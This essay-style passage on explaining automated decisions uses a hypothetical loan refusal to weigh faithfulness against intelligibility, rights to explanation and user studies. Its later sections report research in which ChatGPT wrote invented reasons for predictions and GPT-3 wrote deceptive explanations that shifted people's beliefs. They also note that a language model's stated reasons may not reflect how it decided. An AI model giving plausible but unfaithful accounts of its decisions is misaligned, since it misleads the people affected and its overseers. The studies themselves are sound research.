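# Intelligible and authentic explanations of algorithmic decisions

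## What an explanation of an automated decision has to do

An explanation of an automated decision states why a computer system produced a particular outcome for a particular person, such as why a bank's software turned down her loan application. Such decisions are older than modern AI. Large US retail stores and finance companies began to score credit applicants statistically in the late 1950s, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), and most of the largest US banks had followed by the end of the 1970s. Some newer systems use models that nobody can work through by hand, which makes their decisions harder to explain.

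An explanation of an automated decision has to be *intelligible*, so that its intended reader can understand it and use it correctly. It also has to be *faithful* (some writers prefer *authentic*), meaning that it states what actually produced the output. An explanation can easily meet one of these demands and fail the other.

A hypothetical lender uses a points table to score loan applicants on four features (inputs to a model) and approves anyone who scores at least 200 points. One applicant scores 170.

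| Feature | Her record | Her points | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | One late payment in the past year | 60 | 95 (no late payment) |
| Use of available credit | 80% or more | 35 | 70 (under 30%) |
| Length of credit history | Under three years | 30 | 55 (longer) |
| Recent credit applications | Earns the maximum | 45 | 45 |
| Total | | 170 | 265 |

The late payment lowered her score by 35 points, and her heavy use of credit lowered it by another 35. If she had avoided either one, she would have scored 205 and got the loan. A longer credit history alone would have raised her score only to 195.

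### From the credit file to the letter

The lender buys the applicant's raw data from a credit-reporting agency, which collects account records from creditors. The agency has to match records to people by rule, because creditors sometimes supply a wrong Social Security number or none, and people change their names and addresses. Suppose the late payment belongs to another woman with the same name. A letter that cites payment history is then faithful, since the late payment did lower the applicant's score by 35 points, but it rests on a falsehood about her. The Federal Reserve Board observed that a loan officer who reads a file has a chance to notice such errors, while a scoring system does not. Payment history may be the most valuable reason for the applicant to receive, because she can dispute it.

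Next, software turns the records into features. Use of available credit is her balance divided by her credit limit, and the model's builders sort the result into ranges. If her card issuer raised her limit but never reported the change, the result is too high. Features can also be mislabeled. If the field that programmers named "length of credit history" in fact holds the age of her newest account, a letter citing a short credit history refers to something the system never measured.

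The score is a simple sum of points from a table, but a lender may use more than one table. The Classic FICO score, a version of the most widely used credit score in the United States, had ten variations in 2007, each fitted to a different group of borrowers. If a program computed an applicant's score with one table and picked the reasons from another, it would produce a clear letter with false reasons.

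Each lender then sets its own cutoff, and the score is often only one of several tests. A lender may automatically refuse anyone with a past bankruptcy, or pass borderline cases to an officer. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, which interprets the federal rule on credit notices, requires lenders to take the reasons from the component the applicant failed and to name any factor that triggered an automatic denial. If the applicant had scored 210 and an officer had then refused her after reading her file, a letter citing only her lost points would give false reasons for the refusal, even though she did lose those points.

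The last stage is the letter. In the United States this is an adverse action notice, which a lender sends after refusing credit or worsening its terms. A person, or more often a program, chooses which features to list. In this case, recent credit applications would be a false reason, because the applicant earned every available point for them. A clerk would catch that mistake with only four features, but the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes car lenders with some models that had more than a thousand input variables. These lenders had not validated that their process for selecting reasons produced accurate results. They therefore had no adequate grounds for believing their letters were true, though the examiners did not report that particular letters were false. Even an accurate letter may be terse. The bureau's comment on the rule allows a lender to write "length of residence"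 when the problem was that the residence was too short, so the applicant might read only "use of available credit" and have to guess whether she had used too much or too little.

### How far a person can follow the model

Anyone with a pencil can check a points table. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, built a real one from the records of 10,459 people who had asked for credit secured on their homes. They sorted each variable into ranges, gave each range a value according to how often people in it fell seriously behind, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted inputs to estimate odds. The finished table had 16 variables, and its scale follows a fixed rule:

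score = 500 + 20 × log₂(odds / 50)

A score of 500 means odds of 50 to 1 that the borrower pays, and every further 20 points double the odds. The applicant's gap of 30 points therefore means odds worse by a factor of about 2.8. Because the score is a sum, breaking a refusal down into its parts requires no further theory.

A points table contains human choices that its columns do not show. In Bücker and colleagues' data, the default rate did not rise or fall steadily with the number of months since a borrower's last missed payment. The rules of the competition that supplied the data required a steady trend, so the analysts merged two ranges of months by hand. A borrower in either range gets her points partly because of that merger.

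Many lenders' newer models are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in a number. A person can read any one tree, but she can't read off the effect of a feature, because it depends on the rest of the record. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a traditional table gives using 85 percent of one's credit the same value in a spotless fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. Boosted trees can treat the two files differently.

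This makes it harder to name a leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53 percent of her available card credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, her delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. When they kept her record and the model the same but compared her with people who had passed despite payment histories more like hers, and who used 27 percent of their credit on average, her card use contributed most. The choice of comparison group also affects reasons drawn from a points table, but in a table the points for each answer stay fixed.

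A neural network passes its inputs through layers of multiplication and addition, using weights set in training, sometimes millions of them. The philosopher Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, grades models by how accessible they are to people. An expert can hold a simple linear regression in mind all at once. An expert can still inspect longer models piece by piece, and Zerilli includes boosted trees among these. Every calculation in a deep network can be inspected too, but following the calculations doesn't show how the inputs led to the result. He puts human beings in this last class as well. He seems to grade boosted trees too generously, since he bases the middle grade on linearity and boosted trees are not linear, because the effect of one feature changes with the others.

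A language model is a very large neural network trained to predict text. A lender could give it the applicant's file as prose and ask for a decision with reasons. There would be no column of points, and perhaps no score or cutoff. The model would generate the reasons as fluent sentences, in the same way as it generates the decision. The applicant's letter might read better than one based on a points table, but nothing in this process guarantees that the reasons describe how the model reached the decision.

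### One decision and the whole model

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) calls an explanation of a whole model global and an explanation of a single decision local. The full points table is a global explanation, and the applicant's four entries in it are a local explanation of her refusal. Drawing on earlier work, the paper says a useful local explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. The applicant's entries in the table are enough to answer all three. The main factors were her late payment and her use of credit, and a change in either would have got her the loan. A neighbour with the same file but no late payment would have passed with 205.

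A lender can mislead a borrower by offering a general fact about the model as the reason for one decision. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, attributes about 35 percent of the score's predictive accuracy to payment history and about 30 percent to indebtedness. If a borrower has never paid late and was rejected because of her high balances, the figure for payment history does not explain her rejection. A lender that listed payment history first in every rejection letter because it matters most overall would give her a false reason.

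Some questions, however, cannot be answered from a single case. The applicant who lost 25 points for a short credit history may wonder whether that is fair to young people. To answer that, someone has to examine the whole table and its results across many applicants, which is why Bücker and colleagues assign the search for systematic discrimination to global methods. Someone who asks why she lost 25 points and not 10 must also examine the data and choices the lender used to build the table. A global explanation of a points table contains the local one, since the applicant can look up her own rows. A full description of a neural network also covers her case, but she could not extract anything useful from it.

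### Two ways to fail

Suppose the lender writes to her: "Your profile did not meet our criteria for stability." She can read this without help, so it is intelligible in a limited sense. She might act on it by staying longer in her job. But the table has no feature for stability. Even if the writer meant length of credit history, the sentence leaves out the two features where she lost the most points.

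Now suppose that the lender uses a neural network and sends her a printout of its weights. The printout is faithful, because those weights and her data produced the output, but it is useless to her. Beaudouin and colleagues similarly note that transparency can mean only that information is available in its existing form, and that someone may still have to make it understandable.

An explanation is most at risk of becoming unfaithful during that translation. For complex models, the explanation is usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces it after the model has given its output. Beaudouin and colleagues warn that methods which imitate the model from outside make an educated guess, with "no guarantee that the explanation actually matches the reality of the model". Zerilli is less concerned. He accepts that explanations people can understand often have no fuller, more faithful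 account beneath them, but argues that this is broadly the right approach, because an explanation in terms of goals and beliefs that tracks the system's behaviour is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified. That may be true for someone assessing a system's conduct in general, but it helps the applicant less. To decide whether to contest a late payment or pay down a card, she needs to know which of the two affected the decision.

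*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and shows that formal tests of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Outside lending, a doctor who receives an unfaithful explanation of a diagnosis may rely on the wrong evidence, and a developer misled in the same way may correct the wrong fault.

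The applicant can judge whether a letter is intelligible, but she cannot tell from reading it whether it is faithful, because a false reason may look just like a true one. Checking that requires *traceability*, the ability to follow a decision, and each reason given for it, back to the recorded data, model version, rules and human acts that produced them. To test the reason "use of available credit", someone needs the balance and limit on the day of the decision, along with the table and cutoff then in force. Credit-reporting agencies hold some of this material, and the Federal Reserve Board noted that they can reproduce a person's record as it stood at any point in time. The lender has to keep the rest, generally as logs, which are records that a system writes as it runs.

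### Who uses an explanation

The applicant wants to know what to do next. She may dispute the late payment, pay down her card and apply again, or try another lender. For any of these, a short list of true reasons with her own figures will help her more than a description of the model. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes people in her position as seeking recourse or contesting the system. They may also have questions that a list of features can't answer. *Information That Matters* (2024) let people who knew little about AI, but could be affected by such systems, ask the questions themselves. It found that the intention behind a system was one of the things relevant to them.

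An official or clerk who handles the case needs the explanation before the decision takes effect. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes an operator who approves every output from one who monitors the system and stops it if necessary. A loan officer who approves every output could see that a single late payment lowered the applicant's score by 35 points, ask the applicant about it, and perhaps find the mistaken record. The officer has little time for this, and too much detail would get in the way. Beaudouin and colleagues compare a driver supervising a semi-autonomous car, who needs to know at once that the car has not recognised a cyclist, with the engineers who later investigate a crash and need a detailed record of the car's decision-making.

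Like the engineers, auditors rarely study individual applicants for their own sake, whether they work for the lender or a regulator. They test whether the process that selects reasons is accurate across thousands of letters, as the bureau's examiners directed the car lenders to do. For that they need the model and its records as well as the letters.

A court has to decide whether a particular refusal was lawful, usually long after the event and between parties who disagree about what happened. It needs the reasons for that refusal, in terms a judge can follow, and evidence that they were the reasons at the time. Beaudouin and colleagues think that in a high-stakes lawsuit the court could also need the source code and the training data. The same material would not help the applicant if it came with her refusal letter. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) makes the more general point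 that an explanation made for one role is useless to people in another.

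## Real reasons, justifications and rationalizations

A lender can refuse someone its policy says to refuse, but for a reason unrelated to that policy. Suppose the written policy is still to refuse anyone who scores under 200 on the points table, but a neural network now makes the decisions. From a quirk in its training data, the network has learned to refuse people who upload their bank statement as a scan instead of a digital file. An applicant with a late payment and heavy use of credit uploads a scan, and the network refuses her. It would have approved her if she had sent the digital file. A clerk then looks up her score, finds 170, and writes that the lender refused her because of her late payment and heavy use of credit.

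The refusal was correct under the policy, since she was 30 points short, but the faithful explanation is that she uploaded a scan. A *justification* gives reasons why a decision is acceptable, and those reasons may differ from what produced it. "Our policy is to refuse anyone below 200 points, and you have 170" would be a justification, and a true one. The clerk's letter is a *rationalization*, because it presents a reason found afterwards as the cause. The late payment and the card use are real, but they did not cause the refusal. The clerk is not necessarily lying, since he may assume that the network follows the policy.

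Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, define an explanation as an account of what actually happened in the decision process, and a justification as reasons meant to establish that the decision is legitimate. In their loan example, a lender explains a refusal by telling the applicant that her income is too low to cover the instalments safely. It justifies the refusal by adding that it set the income threshold to keep borrowers from taking on risks they cannot bear. They accept that a justification can appeal to a norm that played no part in the system's design. They also describe a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it wants to support the local economy, but it may be using addresses to keep out people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. They call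 this a strategic justification. It is also a rationalization, because the company offers an acceptable reason in place of the real one.

The real cause of a human decision may not be a reason anyone acted on. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the example of a woman who fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill. Her illness caused the failure, but it did not motivate her. Similarly, a loan officer might refuse an applicant partly because he is tired, but sincerely cite her card balance as the reason.

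### The argument for being owed the real reasons

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model to rate its teachers, and used the ratings in deciding whom to fire. Vredenburgh reports that teachers could find nobody to explain to them why they had lost their jobs. She argues that people in such positions have a moral right to an explanation. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To count as a right, the limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a tolerable cost. An argument that the applicant is owed the real reasons can take the same shape:

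1. People have a weighty interest in being able to correct errors, contest unfair decisions and adapt to the rules of institutions they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. To correct, contest or adapt to a decision, a person needs information about what produced it.
4. A merely plausible reason, one that sounds convincing whether or not it is faithful, misdirects her.
5. Decision-makers can supply the real reasons at a tolerable cost.

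Vredenburgh calls the interest *informed self-advocacy* and includes in it the ability to have a say in the rules. She confines it to powerful institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute goods that matter for justice. Opacity can threaten self-advocacy even when no computer is involved. Her model case is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him or the rules of the court, so he can neither show that he is innocent nor adjust his conduct to the law.

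The applicant needs to know the real cause of the refusal. If the late payment in her file belongs to someone else, she can have it removed, but the network will still refuse her because of the scan. She cannot complain that a file format is no basis for refusing a loan unless she knows it was the reason. If she trusts the letter, pays down her card and applies again with another scan, the network will refuse her even though she now has enough points. Vredenburgh calls false explanations "instrumentally useless or harmful" for this kind of reason.

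She needs to know about what philosophers call difference-makers. Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, describes these as factors without which the decision would have gone the other way. The scan was a difference-maker and the late payment was not. Taylor adds that this information is useful even when the person cannot change the factor. For example, someone whose health insurer rejects her for an existing illness can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system.

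If people get only some evidence that a decision was unfair, and a court or regulator is left to do the explaining, many may not realize they have grounds for a complaint. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test that the employers used. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that result. Vredenburgh points out that most people with the same evidence would not have known what to make of it.

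She thinks people need the rules that the institution applies, the reasons for those rules, and general facts about how people come to satisfy them. She does not think they are usually owed the motivating reasons behind a single decision. Her example is an Australian system that issued welfare debt notices. It spread people's yearly income evenly across the year, so it wrongly billed many who had seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could correct mistaken notices without learning how the system had produced their own. This worked because the published method was the one the system used. A general account of the rules, like an explanation of a single decision, therefore has to be faithful to the system. If the lender published its whole points table, the applicant would still learn nothing about the network that refused her.

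On the burden of providing explanations, Vredenburgh argues that an institution should be able to state its own rules, and that experts can help people use them free of charge. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received refusals that cited a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which paper was missing. Taylor is more doubtful, arguing that difference-makers may be difficult or impossible to extract from opaque systems, and that a good that is too burdensome to provide may not be a right. She recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead. An audit of outcomes could catch the network's fault if somebody thought to compare scanned applications with digital ones, but it would not tell the applicant what to do next. The lender could also avoid the difficulty by going back to the points table, where anyone can read off the difference-makers.

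Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, argue from consent instead. People agree to let companies use their data before anyone can foresee all the uses, so their consent is incomplete unless something assures them that they can trust the company. Kim and Routledge argue that only a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards provides this assurance, and that people therefore have a right to an explanation. In 2019 the Apple Card's algorithm gave Jamie Hansson's husband a credit limit twenty times hers, although the couple filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge think the company should have told her which features it had used. Their claim that nothing else provides the assurance is doubtful, since an independent audit might also reassure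 people. But unlike the argument from self-advocacy, theirs does not depend on whether the customer can act on the reasons. It also doesn't support rationalizations, because an invented reason is a poor basis for trust.

### People misreport their own reasons too

Zerilli objects that people do not meet this standard themselves. He argues that when a machine takes over a role from a person, it should normally be subject to the norms that applied to that person. A city council that bans tall buildings can explain its decision by saying it believed the ban would protect the area's recreational facilities, and is not expected to provide scans of its members' brains. Human brains are at least as complex as neural networks, and he sees no basis for thinking that the reasons given for a network's outputs are a worse guide to its behaviour than human reasons are to human behaviour. He therefore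 considers it a double standard to ask more of the network.

Psychological experiments make the objection harder to dismiss. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes one in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by working out a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would. The shoppers had rationalized their choices without lying. A loan officer may do the same in his letter, and no one would question it.

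The experiment is limited evidence about loan officers. The stockings were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason for their choice, whereas an officer with a written policy and a credit file has real differences to respond to. If officers do often misreport their reasons, that is grounds for checking them more closely, but it doesn't make a false letter more useful to the applicant. Some institutions already decline to take people's word for their reasons. US discrimination law, as Vredenburgh describes it, uses statistical patterns in hiring as evidence because an employer's motives are hard to see in a single case. If a pattern is troubling, the employer must justify the practice.

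Software is also easier to check than a person. The lender can rerun the applicant's file with a digital statement and see whether the decision changes, but it can't do that with an officer who remembers the first reading. Vredenburgh holds that the requirements on algorithms should, for reasons of cost, be at least as strict as those on people. Taylor cites Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argue that automated systems should meet an even higher standard of transparency.

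The comparison with brain scans also overstates what the applicant is asking for. She only wants to know whether the scan or her card balance led to the refusal. Zerilli himself accepts that to call an action justified we have to know why it happened, and that this means knowing that the stated factors were "in fact operative". His objection is a reason not to demand a complete account of the mechanism, but we can still demand that the stated reasons be the real ones.

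### Beliefs and goals in place of mechanisms

Zerilli's further argument doesn't depend on human failings. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals whenever this helps us predict what it will do. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. We can say it believed that snow was a sign of a wolf. This explanation is short, predicts how the classifier will label the next photograph, and shows that its labels are unjustified, because snow is not a property of wolves.

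This is convincing up to a point. "The software treated your scanned statement as a sign of risk" is a better explanation for the applicant than any description of the network's layers, and it is still faithful. The difficulty is Zerilli's test of whether such an explanation is accurate enough, which requires it to predict the system's outputs significantly better than chance and at least as well as human explanations predict human decisions.

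Suppose that people who upload scans also tend to use most of their available credit. The statement "the network refuses people who use most of their credit" would then predict its refusals much better than chance. But if the applicant paid down her card in response, the network would refuse her again. Zerilli considers a similar case, in which a tool rates prisoners' risk of reoffending from their age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race, and an explanation cites race as the reason for a high score. He grants that this explanation is somewhat misleading but thinks it is valuable as long as it predicts the scores. It may well be valuable to an auditor looking for racial disparities, but the applicant wants to change the outcome, and she can only do that by changing something that affects it. For her, a reason that predicts the decision is not enough. The decision must also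 respond when the cited factor changes and the rest of her file stays the same.

### When people want a justification instead

The real reason for a decision may not tell people what they most want to know. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people affected by a decision also ask why the outcome is right. These people tend to see the system as carrying out the intentions of the institution behind it, and they judge it by those intentions. A list of features does not tell them why the outcome is right. If the lender told the applicant about the scan, she would still not know whether it is fair to hold the scan against her.

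Sometimes a person cannot judge a true reason without further information. Vredenburgh mentions employers who reject job applicants because of their credit scores. An applicant who learns this is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this inference is doubtful. In Zerilli's medical example, a system finds that patients with asthma recover better from pneumonia. This is probably because doctors treat them more aggressively. Someone who knew only that the system had counted asthma in a patient's favour could easily draw a dangerous conclusion.

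Kolářová and Schmude therefore want institutions to state the norms and values that guide their use of a system, in a form that people can dispute. They sketch two such statements for an Austrian system, abandoned in 2020, that was meant to rate jobseekers' employability. One sets out arguments for and against the claim that misclassification could harm people, and the other lists the ethical principles behind the system's development. They also cite a food-donation project in which the people affected chose what the algorithm should prioritize. Taking part made them more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere.

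The real reason for a decision matters even when the decision has a good justification. The applicant had 170 points, so she had no claim to the loan under the policy, and a justification would tell her so. But the network would also have refused a scan from her neighbour, who qualifies under the policy with 205 points. He has a strong complaint, and the lender is less likely to discover the fault if it cites the policy whenever the policy justifies a refusal.

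The purpose of a justification can also tempt decision-makers to invent reasons. Tajouri and colleagues judge a justification by whether the recipient can accept the decision as legitimate, and an invented reason can meet that standard better than a true one. They studied university admissions in France, where one department can receive between 500 and 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period. Universities may respond with standard texts that their legal and academic staff prepared in advance. Such a text can hardly report what decided one candidate's case. It often fails as a justification too, because it shows families that the procedure was lawful when they believe that good marks should earn a place. Kolářová and Schmude warn that justifications without explanations to ground them can satisfy readers without being truthful, and they conclude that people need both explanations and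 justifications.

The lender could give the applicant both by deciding her case again. It could write: "Our software wrongly rejected your application because you uploaded a scan. We have now scored it by hand. You have 170 points and need 200. Your late payment and your use of credit each lowered your score by 35 points." The late payment and the use of credit would then be real reasons, because the new decision would depend on them.

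### Explanations at the cost of accuracy

The most recent challenge to the self-advocacy argument is that the explanations it requires make decisions worse. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz agree that people have an interest in understanding and responding to decisions about them. To serve that interest, they argue, explanations must be reliable, meaning that they track the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check them. Both requirements conflict with accuracy in what they call open-ended decision environments, where people cannot fix the criteria for a good decision in advance and have to discover them.

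A magazine hiring a fiction editor may only find out what it is looking for by reading the candidates' work. If it drew up a checklist first, with items such as years of experience, it could give each rejected candidate a verifiable reason, but it might hire a worse editor. Cordasco and Véliz see a similar trade-off in AI systems. They argue that requiring full explanations would systematically lower the quality of decisions, so the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to such explanations. Where institutions do owe people a full explanation, they owe it on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

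The argument is weaker for consumer loans than for the magazine. A lender knows beforehand that it wants to predict repayment. Nobody wrote down the criteria its network learned in training, but they stay fixed once training ends, and the lender can test whether the scan made the difference. Here the real reason would probably improve accuracy, since it would expose a fault. The conflict becomes serious if the lender can meet the demand only by replacing the network with a simpler model that predicts repayment less well.

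Vredenburgh thinks complex algorithms should not be banned everywhere, because accurate ones can help distribute benefits fairly. For her, how much explanation an institution owes depends on what is at stake. If the stakes are high and the institution imposes harms or grants entitlements, she rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. If it hands out benefits, she allows more abstract explanations. She notes that US law requires reasons for every refusal of credit, and she counts credit there as an entitlement.

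*Accuracy is not all you need! (2026)* proposes that people should make the decisions, and recommends against uses of AI that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. If AI has a more limited role, people can explain their decisions even when the system that supports them is opaque. A loan officer who decided by the points table, and used the network only to flag files for a second look, could give the applicant his real reasons. If he followed the network and then looked through her file for reasons, the ones he found would be no more reliable than those the shoppers gave for their choice of stockings.

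## Intelligibility: what a lay reader can understand and use

Suppose the lender goes back from its neural network to the points table, so the applicant's late payment and heavy use of credit are again the real reasons for her refusal. The lender still has to state those reasons in a way she can use. An explanation is intelligible to her if she can restate the reasons in her own words, predict what the system would decide for a different file, notice a mistake, and choose a next step that helps.

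A researcher can turn each of these into a task. If someone asks the applicant why the lender refused her, she should be able to name both reasons. To test prediction, the researcher could show her a file identical to hers except for a long credit history. That file scores 195, so the lender would refuse it, but a reader who thinks a short history was the main problem will predict an approval. To notice a mistake, for example that the late payment belongs to someone else, she needs the payment's date and the creditor's name. To choose a next step, she should be able to tell that paying her card down to under 30 percent of its limit would help, but asking for a raise would not, because the table has no feature for income.

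A reader can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the applicant may name both reasons correctly and still believe she has to fix both, when fixing either would be enough.

### Feeling informed

Researchers often use an easier measure and ask people how well they understand. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) compared these answers with what people could actually do. They asked 40 people from a university mailing list, and then 107 online workers, to act as private lenders on a fictional crowd-lending site. A model made of 100 decision trees predicted the risk that each borrower would miss an instalment. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a table, where coloured shading showed how much each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk, starting from 32 percent, the share of defaults in the data. These amounts are called *attributions*,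 and the 32 percent is their *baseline*.

The online participants first studied the predictions without any explanation and rated their understanding at 4.33 on average on a seven-point scale. After they explored the shaded table, their average rating rose to 4.75. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. They averaged 2.66 correct answers, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their average rating then fell to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanation. The moderated group did slightly better, averaging 2.85 correct answers, and its average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.73. Between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, 63 percent of the moderated group and 72 percent of the online group lowered their rating.

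The participants had learned something about the model, but much less than they thought. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People tend to think they understand crossbows or tides until they have to explain them. In the moderated group, 48 percent of people lowered their rating after just writing an explanation. The online participants spent less time on the task, and their ratings did not fall significantly until they saw how many questions they had got wrong. An applicant who reads a refusal letter gets no such feedback, so she may not realize she misunderstood it until the lender refuses her again.

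The participants' task was harder than hers, because they had to work out how a whole model behaves from single cases, while she needs to understand one refusal. Some may also have given lower ratings because they were disappointed with their marks. But the illusion also affects professionals. Chromik and colleagues cite earlier work in which data scientists and engineers accepted visual explanations uncritically and failed to use them to find faults in a model.

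### Why people prefer short, selective and contrastive reasons

No one explains an event by listing all its causes. A ranger who explains why a forest burned down mentions the lightning, but probably not the dry leaves and certainly not the oxygen. Listeners can supply these conditions themselves, and a full list would obscure what they wanted to know. People also tend to have an alternative in mind when they ask why something happened. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her rather than approving her. A *contrastive* explanation answers this by giving a difference between what happened and that alternative. It can leave out her recent credit applications, since they did not count against her.

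Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested how much people like such explanations. In a 2022 survey, they randomly assigned 698 US residents to one of six scenarios, including a refused loan, a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation. Each participant ranked six explanations of the same decision. One listed all the factors. Others gave only a few, by comparing the person in the scenario with someone who had received the opposite decision, or with her own earlier situation. Another, the *counterfactual explanation*, stated a change that would have altered the outcome. In the loan scenario, that change was being employed with an income above $40,000.

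Across all the scenarios, people ranked the complete list highest for trust, usefulness and understandability, but for the refused loan, the most popular choices were the counterfactual and the comparison with an approved customer. Ahn and colleagues suggest that these styles are particularly useful when a person either wins or loses. Participants found it relatively hard to pick out the important information in the complete list, yet ranked it best for helping them understand the decision. The rankings measure preference rather than understanding, because nobody had to predict a decision or find an error.

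The participants' comments are a reason to treat such preferences with caution. In 135 responses, people judged explanations by whether they mentioned factors the participants considered important or unnecessary. One person in the loan scenario wrote of unemployment, "There is no other reason that matters." That person could not have known how the bank's model worked, and would presumably have liked the same explanation just as much if the model had refused the loan for a different reason.

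Each of these preferences also leaves something out. A short explanation may give the applicant only one of the two changes that would have got her the loan. A selective explanation will probably omit her short credit history, because that alone did not cause the refusal. But with a longer history she would have needed only five more points from other factors.

A contrastive explanation leaves out whatever the two cases have in common. If the lender compares the applicant with her neighbour, whose file is the same except that it has no late payment, the explanation will mention only the late payment. If the lender compares her with an approved customer who also paid late once but uses little of his credit, it will mention only her card use. Both comparisons are accurate, but if all three people have short credit histories, neither will show that this lowered her score by 25 points.

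### The same refusal at three lengths

The lender could write to the applicant, "We would have approved your loan if you had been using less than 30 percent of your available credit." This is true and easy for her to restate and act on. But it will lead her to expect that the lender would also refuse her neighbour, who uses just as much of his credit but passed with 205 points. It also omits the late payment on her record. If that payment was another woman's, the applicant may spend months paying down her card when she could have had the record corrected.

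In three sentences, the lender can give both reasons and the size of the gap: "You scored 170 points and needed 200. Your late payment in the past year and your use of 80 percent or more of your available credit each lowered your score by 35 points. Without the late payment, or with credit use under 30 percent, you would have scored 205." The applicant can then predict her neighbour's result and choose between two remedies. She still can't predict the result for someone with a longer credit history, and she doesn't know how many points she would gain by paying off only part of her balance. She also can't easily tell whether the late payment is hers unless the lender adds the date and the creditor.

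The longest version is the whole points table, with every range, the cutoff and the source of each record. She can use it to work out the result for any file, but it doesn't show her what matters most. She may think payment history is her greatest strength because it earned her 60 points, more than any other feature, and that length of credit history is her main problem because it earned her only 30. To find the real reasons, she has to compare her points for each feature with the maximum and look for the largest differences.

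The lender could send the three-sentence letter, with the date and creditor added, and enclose the table for anyone who wants to check it. To test whether the letter works, it could ask a few readers whether the neighbour would have got the loan, since asking only whether the letter was clear would not be enough.

### Empty and invented reasons

Readers may value an explanation that contains no information. A lender might tell an applicant, "We refused your application because our system assessed it as unsuitable," which only repeats that it refused her. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Malin Eiband and others, which found that such "placebic" explanations can affect trust about as much as real ones.

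Spillner and colleagues studied explanations that sound plausible but have no connection to how a system reached its answer. They asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. They then showed the participants the predictions of a supposed AI system, designed to be right exactly half the time, and let them change their answers. Half of the participants also saw a reason for each prediction. To produce these reasons, the researchers picked a random line of the lyrics and told ChatGPT to write an explanation as if that line had influenced the prediction most.

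The invented reasons did not make people more likely to follow the system. Seven of the 40 people who saw them switched to its answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only the predictions. Those who saw the reasons were also more doubtful that the system would pick that year's winner. Yet they reported more trust in it, with a median score of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

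It does give some evidence that people resist bad reasons when they have already made up their own minds. The applicant is in a weaker position, because she has no answer of her own to compare with the lender's. Even the participants who ignored the system's advice failed to notice a clear sign that its reasons were false. Some explanations mentioned things like the singer's delivery, although the researchers had told participants that the system knew only the artist, country and lyrics. None of the participants pointed this out.

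A larger experiment found that false explanations do change what people believe. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated the truth of 20 news headlines on a scale from 1 to 5. An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their ratings. Some saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

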